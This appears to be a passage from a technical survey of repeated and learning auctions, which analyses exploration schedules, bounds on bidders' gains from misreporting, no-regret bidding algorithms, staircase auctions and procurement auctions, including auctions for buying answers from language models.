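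This example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that more data reduce the expected error. But it shows that the seller can't simply add up all the answers. The seller can instead either use only the answers from exploration rounds, or draw a fresh uniform comparison price in exploitation rounds too, separate from the price it charges.

Learning only from exploration rounds also tightens the limit on lying because, as in Kandasamy and colleagues' mechanism, a liar then has no influence on the rivals' estimates. Two parts of the proof disappear:

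- In rounds that both the liar and its honest self win, they pay the same price, so the lie gains nothing.
- In rounds that only the liar wins, the price is at least as high as the bidder's honest estimate would have been, so the profit is at most Delta_t instead of 3 Delta_t.

Avoided losses are still at most Delta_t, so the gain from lying is at most the total error, one sixth of the published limit. This limit also no longer requires the rivals to be honest, as long as their answers don't respond to what the bidder does.

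Half of this improvement remains even if the seller uses more data. The published proof adds the bounds for all three types of round, but each round belongs to only one type. The largest of the three bounds is 3 Delta_t, so the gain from lying is at most three times the total error.

The table applies these limits to the original running example, with three bidders and h = 0.1. The errors are for simple averages of the exploration answers, with no request features to learn.

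| | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rounds | 63,000 | 7.6 million |
| B's honest profit, almost all from free items | 12,700 | 1.5 million |
| Published limit on the gain from lying | 38,000 | 3.4 million |
| Limit when each round counts only once | 19,000 | 1.7 million |
| Limit when only exploration answers count | 6,300 | 0.6 million |

After a million rounds, the published limit is less than 4% of T, which looks small by Robertson and Koyejo's standard, but it is three times B's honest profit, which is large by the 2007 standard. If only exploration answers are used, the limit is about half of B's profit. These are upper limits, and B would need to know the seller's errors to come near them.

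### How slowly honesty takes over

The table also shows that the ratio improves little with time. The tightest limit falls only from about 50% of B's honest profit after a million rounds to about 38% after a billion.

The formulas explain why. With the theorem's exploration rate, the bound on Delta_t is proportional to t^(−1/3) × (n log t)^((1−h)/3). Dividing it by eta_t cancels the powers of t and leaves

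Delta_t / eta_t ≤ constant × (n log t)^(−h).

The error therefore shrinks relative to exploration only as a power of log t, and that power is very small if h is small. With three bidders and h = 0.1, the last factor is 0.69 at a million rounds and 0.66 at a billion. Halving the million-round value would take a number of rounds with more than 6,000 digits, because n log t would have to grow 1,024-fold. The ratio in the table falls faster because the error of a simple average doesn't have the logarithmic factor that the general bound allows for.

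A larger h would speed this up but give away more items for free. With h = 1, the exploration rate at a million rounds would be 41% instead of 4.4%. The 2007 auction involves a similar tradeoff, with far more free items and a much tighter limit on lying.

More bidders also require more exploration. With ten bidders and h = 0.1, the rate at round 5,000 is

5,000^(−1/3) × (10 × 8.52)^0.4 = 0.058 × 5.92 ≈ 0.35.

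The formula gives an exploration rate of at least 1 for most of the first hundred rounds, so the seller gives away the item in nearly every early round. About 2,360 of the 5,000 rounds, or 47%, are exploration rounds.

### A simulation with toxic comments

Robertson and Koyejo tested their method on a market of this size, with ten agents and 5,000 rounds. The item is a task that people would rather avoid, reading and labeling offensive text. Companies hire workers to do this, and some kinds of text distress some workers more than others, so an auction could send each comment to someone who minds it less.

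The comments came from a public Wikipedia data set, where human raters had marked them as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful toward a group. Each simulated worker had a fixed sensitivity it didn't know about, for example to obscene comments, and lost one unit of utility whenever it read a comment with the matching label. The seller predicted these losses with a linear model based on 30 numerical features of each comment's words.

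The simulation compared three ways to assign the comments:

- Robertson and Koyejo's method, which learns from yes-or-no answers
- direct regression, in which workers report their utility as a number
- uniform assignment, which ignores utility, as in peer-prediction schemes that pay workers for agreeing with one another

Robertson and Koyejo present their results in two charts and give no numbers in the text. One shows welfare regret against an ideal assignment, and the other shows how the losses are distributed among workers. They conclude that the auction improved welfare significantly over uniform assignment and was competitive with direct regression.

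The similar performance of yes-or-no answers and direct regression is less informative than it seems, because a worker here loses either one unit or nothing. As in the running example, the seller can infer the exact outcome from an answer at any comparison price between these two values. The simulation therefore doesn't test the case where yes-or-no answers are at the greatest disadvantage, which is when values vary over a narrow range.

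The auction's advantage over uniform assignment may be larger over a longer period. If the seller followed the theorem's exploration schedule with h = 0.1, it would assign 47% of the comments at random. Its welfare regret would be at least 47% of the regret from uniform assignment, however well it learned.

All workers in the simulation answer honestly, and the simulation measures only welfare. It therefore tests whether the seller can learn from honest answers, but not whether workers would have a reason to give them. It also can't distinguish between the earlier auctions that Robertson and Koyejo group under direct regression, because they describe these auctions as differing in their payments, which cancel out of welfare.

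The workers' pay raises a separate problem, because the guarantee that honest bidders don't lose in the long run depends on free items being worth something to them. An unpaid random assignment to read toxic comments has negative value. Exploration would then leave honest workers worse off and provide no profit to compare with the gain from lying. The seller could fix this by paying one unit, the largest possible loss, for every assignment and deducting the auction price from it in exploitation rounds. Every assignment would then be worth between 0 and 1 to the worker, as the theorem requires. Landolt and colleagues' planner does something similar when it pays households their highest possible cost in question rounds.

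Even then, workers might earn little in exploitation rounds, because the auction would pay the chosen worker the second-lowest expected loss. With ten workers, at least two will often hardly mind a given comment, so the payment would be close to zero.

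## 2020 to 2024: bidding algorithms that may not settle on the truth

An honest bid is always a best choice in a second-price auction, but often it isn't the only one. If A bids 0.8, B earns nothing whether it bids 0.6, 0.3 or 0. A bidder who understands the auction can bid its value. Many advertisers instead use software that tries different bids and favours the ones that have earned the most. Such software learns to bid honestly only if honest bids earn more than other bids.

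In this setting, the bidders know what the item is worth to them but must learn how to bid, while the seller has nothing to learn.

### Rules that favour the best bid so far

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, defined a broad class of such software, called mean-based learning rules. These rules rarely pick a bid that would have earned much less than another over all past rounds. More exactly, whenever the total one bid would have earned is lower than another's by more than d × T, the rule picks the lower-earning bid in the next round with probability at most d, where d tends to zero as T grows.

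Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* that epsilon-greedy with a falling exploration rate is mean-based. Multiplicative weights, another standard rule, shifts more gradually. It picks each bid with probability proportional to that bid's weight. After each round, it multiplies each bid's weight by e^(s × u), where u is what that bid would have earned and s is the learning speed, usually about 1/√T.

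Mean-based bidders are easy to exploit if the seller can change the rules. Braverman and colleagues describe a seller who gives the item away early to lure a buyer into bidding high, then charges high prices near the end and collects almost all of the buyer's value. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for learning rules that resist exploitation by a seller who can change the auction format every round. The results below concern sellers who only use truthful auctions.

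### Values that change every round

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, proved that mean-based bidders do become truthful in repeated second-price auctions, under three conditions:

- Each bidder's value changes at random every round.
- A bidder's highest rival value can fall anywhere on the grid of possible values, with at least some fixed probability for each.
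- Every bidder starts with a long phase of uniformly random bids.

In the initial phase, rival bids are random, so they regularly fall where an untruthful bid costs the bidder money, and the truthful bid builds a lead over the alternatives. Once the lead is large enough, every bidder bids truthfully most of the time. Rival bids still vary because rivals' values vary, so untruthful bids keep costing money and the lead keeps growing.

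With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the theorem requires about 5.9 million initial rounds of random bidding to reduce the part of the failure bound that depends on those rounds to 4%. In simulations of such a market, epsilon-greedy bidders became truthful in their exploitation rounds much sooner than the theory predicts.

### Values that stay the same

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, reached the opposite result for two bidders with fixed values. Both bidders use multiplicative weights at the same speed and never bid above their values. The bidder with the higher value learns to win every round, but the loser keeps making every bid from zero up to its value with positive probability. The average price therefore stays below the second-highest value, however long the auction runs. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price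 was about 0.27.

Suppose A and B bid this way, with fixed values of 0.8 and 0.6 and no C. At first both bid at random. When A bids 0.4 and loses to B, A's software calculates that 0.7 would have won at a profit, and it soon bids above 0.6 almost every time. From then on, no bid would earn B anything, so the weights of B's bids stop changing, and B goes on bidding 0.2 or 0.5 about as often as it did when A stopped losing.

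B does learn something beforehand, because a higher bid would have won more of the early rounds. But A makes losing bids in only about 1/s rounds, and each such round changes the logarithms of B's weights by at most about s, so the total change is bounded by a constant that does not depend on T. If both bidders start with all their bids equally likely, the average price in this example ends up at roughly 0.4 instead of 0.6. The seller loses about a third of its benchmark revenue, so its revenue regret grows in proportion to T. After the early rounds A wins, so welfare regret hardly grows.

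Changing values would have kept B's software learning. If A's value were sometimes 0.3, B could win those rounds by bidding 0.6 but not by bidding 0.2. Kolumbus and Nisan instead attribute the contrast with the 2020 result to the initial phase of random bids in that result. With a long enough random phase, B's software would also learn to bid truthfully, because the lead that truthful bidding gains during the phase never shrinks afterwards, although with fixed values it stops growing once A always wins.

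Fixed values may be realistic for some ads. Deng and colleagues give the example of a few large travel agencies competing for the same hotel-booking ad slot. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the revenue loss to be smaller when many advertisers take part and their values vary from auction to auction.

The loser's indifference also gives users a reason to misreport their values to their own bidding software. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, a user values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5. If the user enters 0.4, the software always loses. If the user enters 1, it always wins at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13 per round. The second-price auction is therefore exactly truthful for anyone who bids directly, but not for users who bid through this software. In a first-price auction, by contrast, if the bids settle into a stable pattern, the winner pays about the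 second-highest value and users gain nothing by misreporting.

A winner could also pay a rival to bid low. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that a tiny payment is enough, since the loser would otherwise earn nothing. If A offered B 0.01 for every round B bids zero, B's software would learn to bid zero and A would get the item for free.

### Epsilon-greedy bidders

Multiplicative weights fail, but some other mean-based rules may succeed. For mean-based rules in general, Kolumbus and Nisan prove only that the bidder with the higher value always wins if the bids settle into a stable pattern.

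Epsilon-greedy software would learn to bid truthfully in this example if it had data on what every bid would have earned. Suppose bids come in steps of 0.1. After A first tries a random bid of 0.5, B's true value of 0.6 has a higher average payoff than 0.5 or any lower bid. A truthful bid never earns less than any other bid in later rounds, so 0.6 keeps the best average and B bids it in every exploitation round. Epsilon-greedy chooses the bid with the best average however small its lead, whereas multiplicative weights barely respond to a lead this small. If B had only the results of its own bids, a lower bid could have the best average by chance.

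*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated this harder case with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each bid's current and future payoff. The bidders explored by epsilon-greedy. In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, second-price bids rose to the competitive level, while first-price bids averaged 0.24 for an item worth 1. But both bidders had the same value, so neither was a permanent loser like B. Banchio and Skrzypacz also set the highest allowed bid slightly below that value, so that bidders would not be indifferent between the competitive bid and a lower one.

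### Every deterministic auction has the same problem

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that no deterministic truthful auction solves the problem when both bidders use multiplicative weights at similar speeds and the winner makes a profit. In any such auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The winner's software therefore learns to stay above that bid, and the runner-up then loses with every bid up to its own value.

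Learning speeds can change the outcome. If the winner's learning speed is s_W, it needs about 1/s_W rounds to learn to win every time. During those rounds, truthful bidding gains a lead of order 1/s_W over the runner-up's other bids. The runner-up's software multiplies this lead by its own learning speed, s_R, so the ratio s_R/s_W determines how far its weights move. The runner-up never settles on truthful bidding if this ratio stays bounded as T grows, but in many auctions, including the second-price auction, it does if the ratio grows without limit.

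This can take a very long time. If A learns at speed T^(−0.5) and B at T^(−0.4), then even with a million rounds B is only about four times as fast as A. The seller also can't rely on the loser having the faster software. If the two values come from the same distribution and the speeds don't depend on them, the loser is no faster than the winner at least half the time.

### A random sale that rewards the truth

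Aggarwal and colleagues solve the problem with a strictly truthful auction, in which a bidder earns less by lying than by bidding truthfully, whatever the others bid. Their main example is the "staircase auction", in which the seller draws one of the two bidders at random and gives it the item with probability equal to its bid. With the truthful payment, this is equivalent on average, for the bidder drawn, to the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method from the previous section with a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

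A bidder with value v who bids b earns vb/2 − b²/4 on average, which is (v − b)²/4 less than it would earn by bidding v. The table shows B's average profit from four bids.

| B's bid | Second-price, A bids 0.7 | Second-price, A bids 0.2 | Free exploration round | Staircase auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.0275 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0675 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0875 |
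| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |

Only the last column favours 0.6 over 0.5. B can't learn to bid honestly from the free exploration rounds of an epsilon-greedy auction, because those rounds ignore the bids and every bid earns the same. They are meant to inform the seller, whereas the staircase auction informs the bidders' software.

The seller needs the staircase auction only occasionally. Suppose it runs one with probability q in each round and a second-price auction otherwise. Honesty never earns less in the second-price auction, and in the staircase auction it earns at least some amount c more than any lie. Its lead therefore grows by at least q × c per round, whatever the rivals do. After

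d × T / (q × c)

rounds, the lead exceeds d × T, and mean-based software rarely lies from then on. Since d tends to zero as T grows, q can too, and the mixture becomes almost identical to a second-price auction.

The same method works for any truthful auction and any number of bidders. It also leaves bidders almost no reason to lie to their own software, since each bidder's software ends up bidding the value it was given, whatever the others report. However, A could still pay B to bid zero, because doing so would cost B only 0.09 × q per round, which A could afford to cover.

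### What the lessons cost in revenue

Aggarwal and colleagues measure revenue regret against a second-price auction with truthful bids. The regret arises from the bidders' learning rather than the seller's.

Suppose first that the seller must use the same auction in every round. It loses revenue in two ways:

- Until the bids become truthful, it can lose up to the whole second-highest value in each round. With d of about 1/√T, this phase lasts on the order of √T/q rounds.
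- Afterwards, it still runs the staircase auction in a share q of the rounds, which loses on the order of q × T.

A larger q shortens the first phase but increases the loss afterwards. The two losses balance when q is about T^(−1/4), and each is then of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. No truthful auction that stays the same throughout can do better against multiplicative weights with a learning rate of about 1/√T. Such an auction must sometimes give the runner-up the item for it to learn, and continues to do so after it has learned.

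If the seller can change the auction once, it can run the staircase auction alone for the first d × T/c rounds, which is of order √T, and then switch permanently to the second-price auction. The runner-up's software learns nothing more after the switch, but truthful bidding keeps the lead it has gained over other bids. The total regret is of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors. The seller must fix the switching date in advance so that bidders can't manipulate it.

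A more elaborate schedule can't improve this rate. A bid one step from the bidder's true value loses at most one step's worth of profit per round, so multiplicative weights need on the order of √T rounds to distinguish it from the truthful bid. The bound holds even if the seller knows both values when choosing the schedule.

Regret of order √T is lower than the T^(2/3) of the exactly truthful ad auctions from 2009, but those auctions also had to learn click-through rates. The constants here are large. If bids move in steps of 0.1, bidding 0.5 instead of 0.6 costs B only 0.0025 per staircase round. At a learning speed of 1/√T, reducing the weight of 0.5 to 1% of the weight of 0.6 takes about 1,840 × √T rounds. That is longer than an entire auction of a million rounds. In an auction of a billion rounds, it is about 58 million rounds, or 6% of the total, and the seller loses somewhat more than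 20 million of its 600 million benchmark revenue, compared with about 200 million if it ran only second-price auctions.

A finer grid of bids slows learning further. With H steps between 0 and 1, no auction for two bidders can guarantee that every untruthful bid reduces the bidder's payoff by more than order 1/H². With n bidders, the staircase auction draws each of them less often, which reduces c in proportion to 1/n. Aggarwal and colleagues assume that the software learns from what every possible bid would have earned. Their method also works, but more slowly, if the software learns only from the results of its own bids.

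### When honest reports earn nothing in the same round

None of these results covers bidders who discover their values only after receiving the item, as in the asymptotically truthful auctions of Nazerzadeh, Kandasamy, Robertson and their colleagues. They therefore don't show whether learning algorithms would come to bid truthfully in those auctions, and there are reasons to doubt it.

In Robertson and Koyejo's auction, a customer's answer affects only later rounds, so yes and no earn the same profit in the current round. Software that evaluates each answer by that round's profit therefore gets no feedback favoring the truth, just as B's software got none favoring 0.6. The consequences could be worse than in Kolumbus and Nisan's example, where B's low bids reduced revenue but A still won. False answers would corrupt the seller's estimates, so the wrong bidder could win.

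More sophisticated software could track how its answers affect later rounds, but it might then learn to give false answers. The asymptotic guarantees allow a total gain from lying of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds if we ignore constants. Software that can detect differences of order √T, or 1,000, could detect a gain that large. This adds to the older objection that even small gains may tempt a bidder, because software could pursue them without anyone deciding to lie. However, the proven limits may be far above what a bidder could actually gain, and none of the papers tests this.

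The convergence proofs don't carry over either. Feng and colleagues rely on a truthful bid never earning less than a lie in any round, so that the lead of truthful bidding can't shrink. An asymptotic guarantee allows a lie to earn more in some rounds. Mixing in a staircase auction could offset this if each lie lost more there than it could gain elsewhere, but that auction works only for bidders who know their values before the sale.

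## 2025 to 2026: how much regret buys how much truthfulness

The designer of a learning auction can make lying unprofitable and accept regret of order T^(2/3), or can seek lower regret by leaving bidders a small incentive to lie and hoping they ignore it. Several recent papers study this tradeoff. Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026) give the fullest treatment in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, which studies a buyer choosing among suppliers rather than a seller choosing among bidders.

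### Second prices for a buyer

An electricity operator that pays customers to use less power at peak times doesn't know what the reduction costs each customer. It also has to learn how much each customer's reduction is worth, which depends on the weather and the load on the grid. In Chen and colleagues' model, n suppliers each name an asking price once, before the first round. In every round, the buyer sees which of g contexts applies, picks one supplier or none, and observes what the service was worth.

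Suppose there is only one context. The services of A, B and C are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to the buyer on average, and they cost the suppliers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The surplus, value minus cost, is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so an informed buyer picks A. The critical payment is now the highest ask at which A would still win. B offers a surplus of 0.4, so A wins with any ask below 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the buyer pays A 0.4. As in an ordinary second-price auction, A can do no better than ask for its true cost. If all the services were equally valuable, the lowest ask would win and the buyer would pay the second-lowest.

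Chen and colleagues measure welfare regret, which here is the surplus lost compared with always picking the best supplier.

### Prices that stop learning

Their explore-then-commit mechanism is a procurement version of the two-phase mechanism from 2009. The buyer pays 1, the highest possible cost, in each of M exploration rounds, then stops updating its estimates and uses them to choose suppliers and set prices. The mechanism is again exactly truthful, and an honest supplier never loses money. With M of order (ng)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), the regret is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors.

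Their other mechanism, frozen-payment UCB, explores for only about √(ngT) rounds and then freezes only the prices. The buyer continues to pick suppliers by UCB and learn from every round, which keeps regret at order √(ngT). With three suppliers, one context and a million rounds, explore-then-commit needs about 14,400 exploration rounds, while frozen-payment UCB needs about 1,700.

The drawback of the shorter exploration phase is that prices and choices no longer use the same estimates. Suppose bad luck in the exploration rounds gives estimates of 0.74 for A and 0.66 for B, instead of 0.80 and 0.60. A's frozen price is then 0.74 − (0.66 − 0.20) = 0.28, and B's is 0.66 − (0.74 − 0.30) = 0.22.

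Under explore-then-commit, B wins every later round with an honest ask and gains 0.02 each time. The buyer has the wrong supplier, but neither A nor B could do better by lying. Under frozen-payment UCB, the buyer soon discovers that A is better and picks it almost every time, at a price of 0.28 for a service that costs A 0.30. A would do better to ask for so much that it never wins. B would like to serve at 0.22 but loses to A. By asking for less than 0.10, B could offer the higher surplus, win, and still receive 0.22.

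### How much a lie can gain

Chen and colleagues bound the gain from lying by comparing both the lying and the honest supplier with what an honest supplier would earn from a buyer who knew the true values. That benchmark is p − k per round if positive and zero otherwise, where p is the supplier's critical payment at the true values and k is its cost. Let e be the largest error in the supplier's frozen prices.

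- A liar can at best arrange to serve exactly when the frozen price covers its cost. It then earns at most e per round more than the ideal.
- An honest supplier earns at most e less than the ideal in rounds where UCB makes the right choice. In a round where UCB chooses wrongly, it can lose up to 1 more.

If Z is the expected number of wrong choices when the supplier is honest, lying therefore gains at most

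2 × (T − M) × e + Z.

The price error e is at most twice the error in the estimated values after exploration, so it is of order √(ng/M). To limit Z, Chen and colleagues need a margin condition. In every context, when the supplier asks for its true cost, the best option must lead the next best by at least some amount r. UCB then makes at most about ng/r² wrong choices, up to logarithms. The total gain from lying is of order

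ng/r² + T × √(ng/M).

With M of order √T and r of at least about T^(−3/8), this comes to T^(3/4), or T^(−1/4) per round. Over a million rounds that is about 0.03 per round if we ignore constants, compared with A's honest profit of 0.10. Halving the average gain takes 16 times as many rounds.

Near-ties violate the margin condition. Chen and colleagues argue that near-ties are rare when costs and values vary smoothly, but their formula gives little support for this at ordinary scales. For three suppliers, three contexts and a million rounds, the required lead is about 0.07 even if the formula's unspecified leading constant is set to 1. If differences in surplus have a probability density of 1 near zero, the resulting bound on the chance of a near-tie exceeds 100%.

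However, the price term in the bound is too pessimistic for a market with a clear winner. If the lead r is larger than the price error e, the frozen price lies on the same side of the supplier's cost as the correct price. A supplier then wants to win exactly when it should, and an honest ask gets it the outcome it wants except in the Z rounds where UCB errs. The gain from lying is therefore at most Z. In the example, A leads by 0.10, and after 1,700 exploration rounds its price is typically off by less than 0.03, so an error as large as the one above would be extremely rare. The price term matters when the lead is smaller than the price error, which the margin condition allows because T^(−3/8) is much smaller than T^(−1/4).

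Frozen-payment UCB also weakens the participation guarantee, because a supplier like A in the example can lose money round after round. But an honest supplier's expected loss can't exceed the same T^(3/4), because the bound also covers the deviation of withdrawing after the exploration phase.

### The cheapest combination

Chen and colleagues then prove that a design can't have both low regret and a small gain from lying if the buyer sets prices from M exploration rounds that ignore the asks and never updates those prices.

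The proof needs only one supplier, whom the buyer should use whenever its cost is below the value of its service. Suppose that value is 0.500 and the price, frozen after M = 10,000 trials, is 0.490, an error of two standard deviations. A supplier with a cost of 0.495 should serve, but it loses 0.005 each time it does. If asking for 0.505 would get it out of serving, it gains by lying. The buyer could remove this incentive to lie by treating asks of 0.495 and 0.505 alike, but it would then either use a supplier whose cost is 0.505 or turn away one whose cost is 0.495. Either mistake loses 0.005 of welfare per round. In general, the loss per round is of order 1/√M, and it lasts for the remaining T − M rounds.

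The exploration rounds have their own cost. A buyer that ignores the asks can't tell a supplier with a cost of 0 from one with a cost of 1. If the service is worth 0.5, the buyer loses an average of 0.25 per round across these two cases, whatever it does. Together, the two arguments give

gain from lying + C × regret ≥ c × (M + (T − M)/√M),

where c and C are constants that don't depend on T or M. The table shows the expression in brackets for a million rounds.

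| Exploration rounds M | (T − M)/√M | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 19,900 |
| 100,000 | 2,800 | 102,800 |

Because the constants are unknown, only the proportions are meaningful. The sum is smallest, at about 18,800, when M is about 6,300. In general, the best M and the smallest sum are both of order T^(2/3). A buyer who requires regret of order √T can use only about √T exploration rounds, which leaves a possible gain from lying of order T^(3/4).

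Explore-then-commit already achieves the best order of regret and leaves nothing to gain from lying. Chen and colleagues also describe a "balanced" version of frozen-payment UCB with about T^(2/3) exploration rounds. Its regret and its gain from lying are both of order T^(2/3), and it needs the margin condition, so by these rates it has no advantage over explore-then-commit. Giving up exact truthfulness makes sense only with the shorter exploration phase, for a buyer who cares much more about welfare than about lying.

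The bound measures what a supplier could gain if it saw the results of the exploration rounds before choosing its ask. In the mechanism, suppliers choose their asks before the first round, when they can't know whether their price will come out too high or too low. The bound doesn't measure how much they could gain under that uncertainty.

It also covers only frozen prices, so it doesn't apply to the random rebates from 2010, which achieve regret of order √T but make payments highly variable. The √T regret of frozen-payment UCB is also consistent with the 2020 lower bound on three regrets taken together, because prices that are off by T^(−1/4) can cost the buyer or the suppliers T^(3/4) in total.

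### Forty runs with strategic suppliers

Chen and colleagues simulated a market with three suppliers and three contexts. The table shows average welfare regret over 40 runs, with standard errors in brackets. For the "strategic" column, a computer search chose the suppliers' asks from their true costs and a grid with steps of 0.1.

| Rounds | Frozen-payment UCB, honest | Frozen-payment UCB, strategic | Explore-then-commit, honest |
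|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370.3 (2.1) | 804.6 (324.4) | 711.6 (1.6) |
| 100,000 | 412.2 (1.9) | 650.6 (226.0) | 1,123.0 (2.0) |
| 200,000 | 451.1 (2.3) | 454.7 (2.7) | 1,786.4 (2.5) |
| 500,000 | 499.5 (3.3) | 502.0 (3.4) | 3,288.6 (2.4) |
| 1,000,000 | 528.3 (3.3) | 531.1 (3.5) | 5,235.3 (4.5) |

With honest suppliers, frozen-payment UCB has about half the regret of explore-then-commit at 50,000 rounds and a tenth at a million. Almost all the regret of explore-then-commit comes from its exploration phase, which at a million rounds lasts 20,800 rounds and loses about 0.25 per round on average.

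In runs of 50,000 rounds, regret more than doubles when suppliers' asks are strategic, but the standard error is 324. We would expect this average and spread if one or two of the 40 runs each lost very roughly 9,000 out of a possible 35,000 while the others hardly changed. In runs this short, the buyer explores for only 224 rounds, or about 25 for each combination of supplier and context, so its frozen prices are typically off by about 0.1. In runs of 200,000 rounds or more, strategic asks make almost no difference to regret.

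The search could use the random outcomes of each run, which real suppliers don't know when they name their asks, so it was harsher than reality in that respect. But the market was an easy one, because the best supplier leads by at least 0.25 in every context and prices have to be far off before lying is profitable. The table also records only lost welfare, not what suppliers gained by lying, so it doesn't test the T^(3/4) bound directly.

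### Buying answers from language models

Language models suit such auctions because companies offer models of different quality at different prices, and a user can't know in advance which will answer a given question well. Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, let providers bid their costs while the user learns how each model's quality depends on features of the query. They report an auction that is truthful on average over its own random draws and has regret of order √T.

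Patra and colleagues measure regret against the auction that would leave the user best off, not the one that maximizes welfare. The user-optimal auction replaces each provider's cost c with a higher "virtual cost", c + F(c)/f(c), where F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is at most c and f is the corresponding density. Suppose there is one provider, its answer is worth 0.8, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The efficient rule buys whenever the cost is below 0.8, but the critical payment is then 0.8, so the user gains nothing. The virtual cost is 2c, so the user's best rule buys only when the cost is below 0.4. The payment is then 0.4, and the user's average gain is 0.16. Average welfare falls from 0.32 to 0.24, but this loss counts as zero regret under their measure.

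Chen and colleagues object that regret in virtual costs isn't a loss of welfare, a payment or a loss to the buyer. They are right for any single market with given costs, but averaged over the distribution of costs, virtual surplus in a truthful auction equals the buyer's surplus, so the measure suits a user who wants the best deal.

The more serious question is whether the auction is truthful. Patra and colleagues turn the 2010 rebates around. With a small probability q, the user replaces a provider's bid with a random higher one, and it pays a large bonus if the provider still wins. As with the original rebates, this works only if a better bid never costs a provider any business. Chen and colleagues point to two steps in the proof of that property that need further justification:

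- **Estimates that don't depend on bids.** The user keeps a list of active providers and gives test queries only to those on it. Patra and colleagues treat the resulting estimates as independent of the bids, but the bids help determine who is on the list.
- **Lists that only grow.** The proof states that if one provider lowers its bid, every provider on the list stays on it. But a lower bid from A raises the top score, and this can push B off the list.

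Chen and colleagues conclude that the proof doesn't establish exact truthfulness, though the auction may still be approximately truthful. Patra and colleagues do not appear to have replied. The argument for the 2020 ad auction by Abhishek, Jain and Gujar has a similar weakness, and Gujar is a co-author of both papers.

The bonus itself has another problem, which Chen and colleagues don't mention. The 2010 method redraws a bid repeatedly so that the payments fit the changed allocation rule. Patra and colleagues draw only once. Suppose A's cost is 0.3, it wins with any bid below 0.4, the highest possible cost is 1, and q is 1%. An honest A earns exactly 0.1 on average. If A bids 0.1 instead, it loses 0.2 in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, its replacement bid falls below 0.4 a third of the time, and A then receives 90.1. Its average profit is

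−0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × (1/3) × 89.8 ≈ 0.1013,

so the lie gains about 1.3%. Repeated draws would repair this, but not the gaps in the proof about the list. The simulation in the paper doesn't settle the matter, because it draws the bids from a fixed model and measures only regret and revenue.

### Providers who don't know their own costs

A provider may not know in advance how long its model's answers will be, and therefore how much they will cost. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, design a platform for this case. The user sets a minimum quality, and the platform learns which providers meet it. Any provider that may still qualify and has served too few queries gets some at random, for which the user pays the highest possible cost. The other queries go to the provider with the lowest bid after an allowance for uncertainty,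 and that provider receives its critical payment.

Rontogiannis and colleagues show that a provider does best to bid its current estimate of its own cost if it judges each strategy by the worst case. The provider knows neither its rivals' costs nor how many queries are still to come. In the worst case the current query is the last one, so only the current payment matters and the usual second-price argument applies. This guarantee is close to the one-round truthfulness of Zhang and Luo's ad auction. It doesn't cover a provider that expects thousands more queries and plans for them.

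The price the user pays converges to the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers. The average gap shrinks at best as T^(−1/3), which gives the familiar total of T^(2/3) over T rounds.

In simulations with 70,000 queries, the platform eventually sent at least 96% of them to the cheapest qualified model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where a close competitor qualified, the user ended up paying 12% less than the listed price, not counting exploration. On school mathematics problems, the nearest qualified competitor was much more expensive, and the user paid 37% more than the listed price. A second-price rule can therefore cost a buyer more than fixed prices when competition is weak. (The costs are assumptions, since Rontogiannis and colleagues divided listed prices by 1.25 to get them.)

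### Where √T is enough

In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) give a mechanism that keeps every participant truthful in every round with high probability, and its regret is of order n√T. They also prove that no mechanism with this guarantee can have regret of a lower order. Differences between their problem and an auction explain the better rate.

A company pays n people to label images and usually can't check the answers, so it pays each labeller according to whether their label matches a colleague's. Looking at an image carefully takes effort, worth 0.1 in this example. Suppose half the images show cats and half show tigers, and labellers who look are right 90% of the time. A labeller who sees a cat then expects an honest colleague to report a cat with probability 0.82. If the company pays 5/32 for a match and charges 5/32 for a mismatch, honest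 work earns an average of 0.64 × 5/32 = 0.1, which just covers the effort. A labeller who answers without looking earns zero on average.

This is the lowest payment that works, but it leaves no room for error. If labellers are right only 80% of the time, honest work earns about 0.056, so nobody will do it. A company that doesn't know the accuracy has to add a safety margin, and regret is the total it pays above the minimum. The margin can shrink in proportion to the error in the company's estimate of how labels match. That error falls as 1/√t, so the extra payments add up to order √T for each labeller.

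Several assumptions make this possible:

- Everyone labels every image, so the company gets the same data whatever it pays. It needs no exploration rounds, whereas an auctioneer learns only about the bidder who gets the item.
- Labellers care only about the current round. One who looked ahead might give noisy answers on purpose, because the margin is larger when labels match less reliably.
- Each labeller's accuracy stays the same over time, and different observations lead a labeller to expect different reports from its colleague.
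- The company can buy correct labels for a short initial phase, until its estimates are good enough for the margin to work.

The initial phase grows only as log log T but can still be expensive. In a simulation with three labellers and a million images, it took roughly 100,000 rounds. At the assumed price of 3 per correct label, that comes to about 300,000, a third of the 900,000 that the labellers' effort costs over the whole run. In 1,000 runs, no labeller could have gained in any round by lying or not looking at the image.

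### What tolerance is worth to a seller

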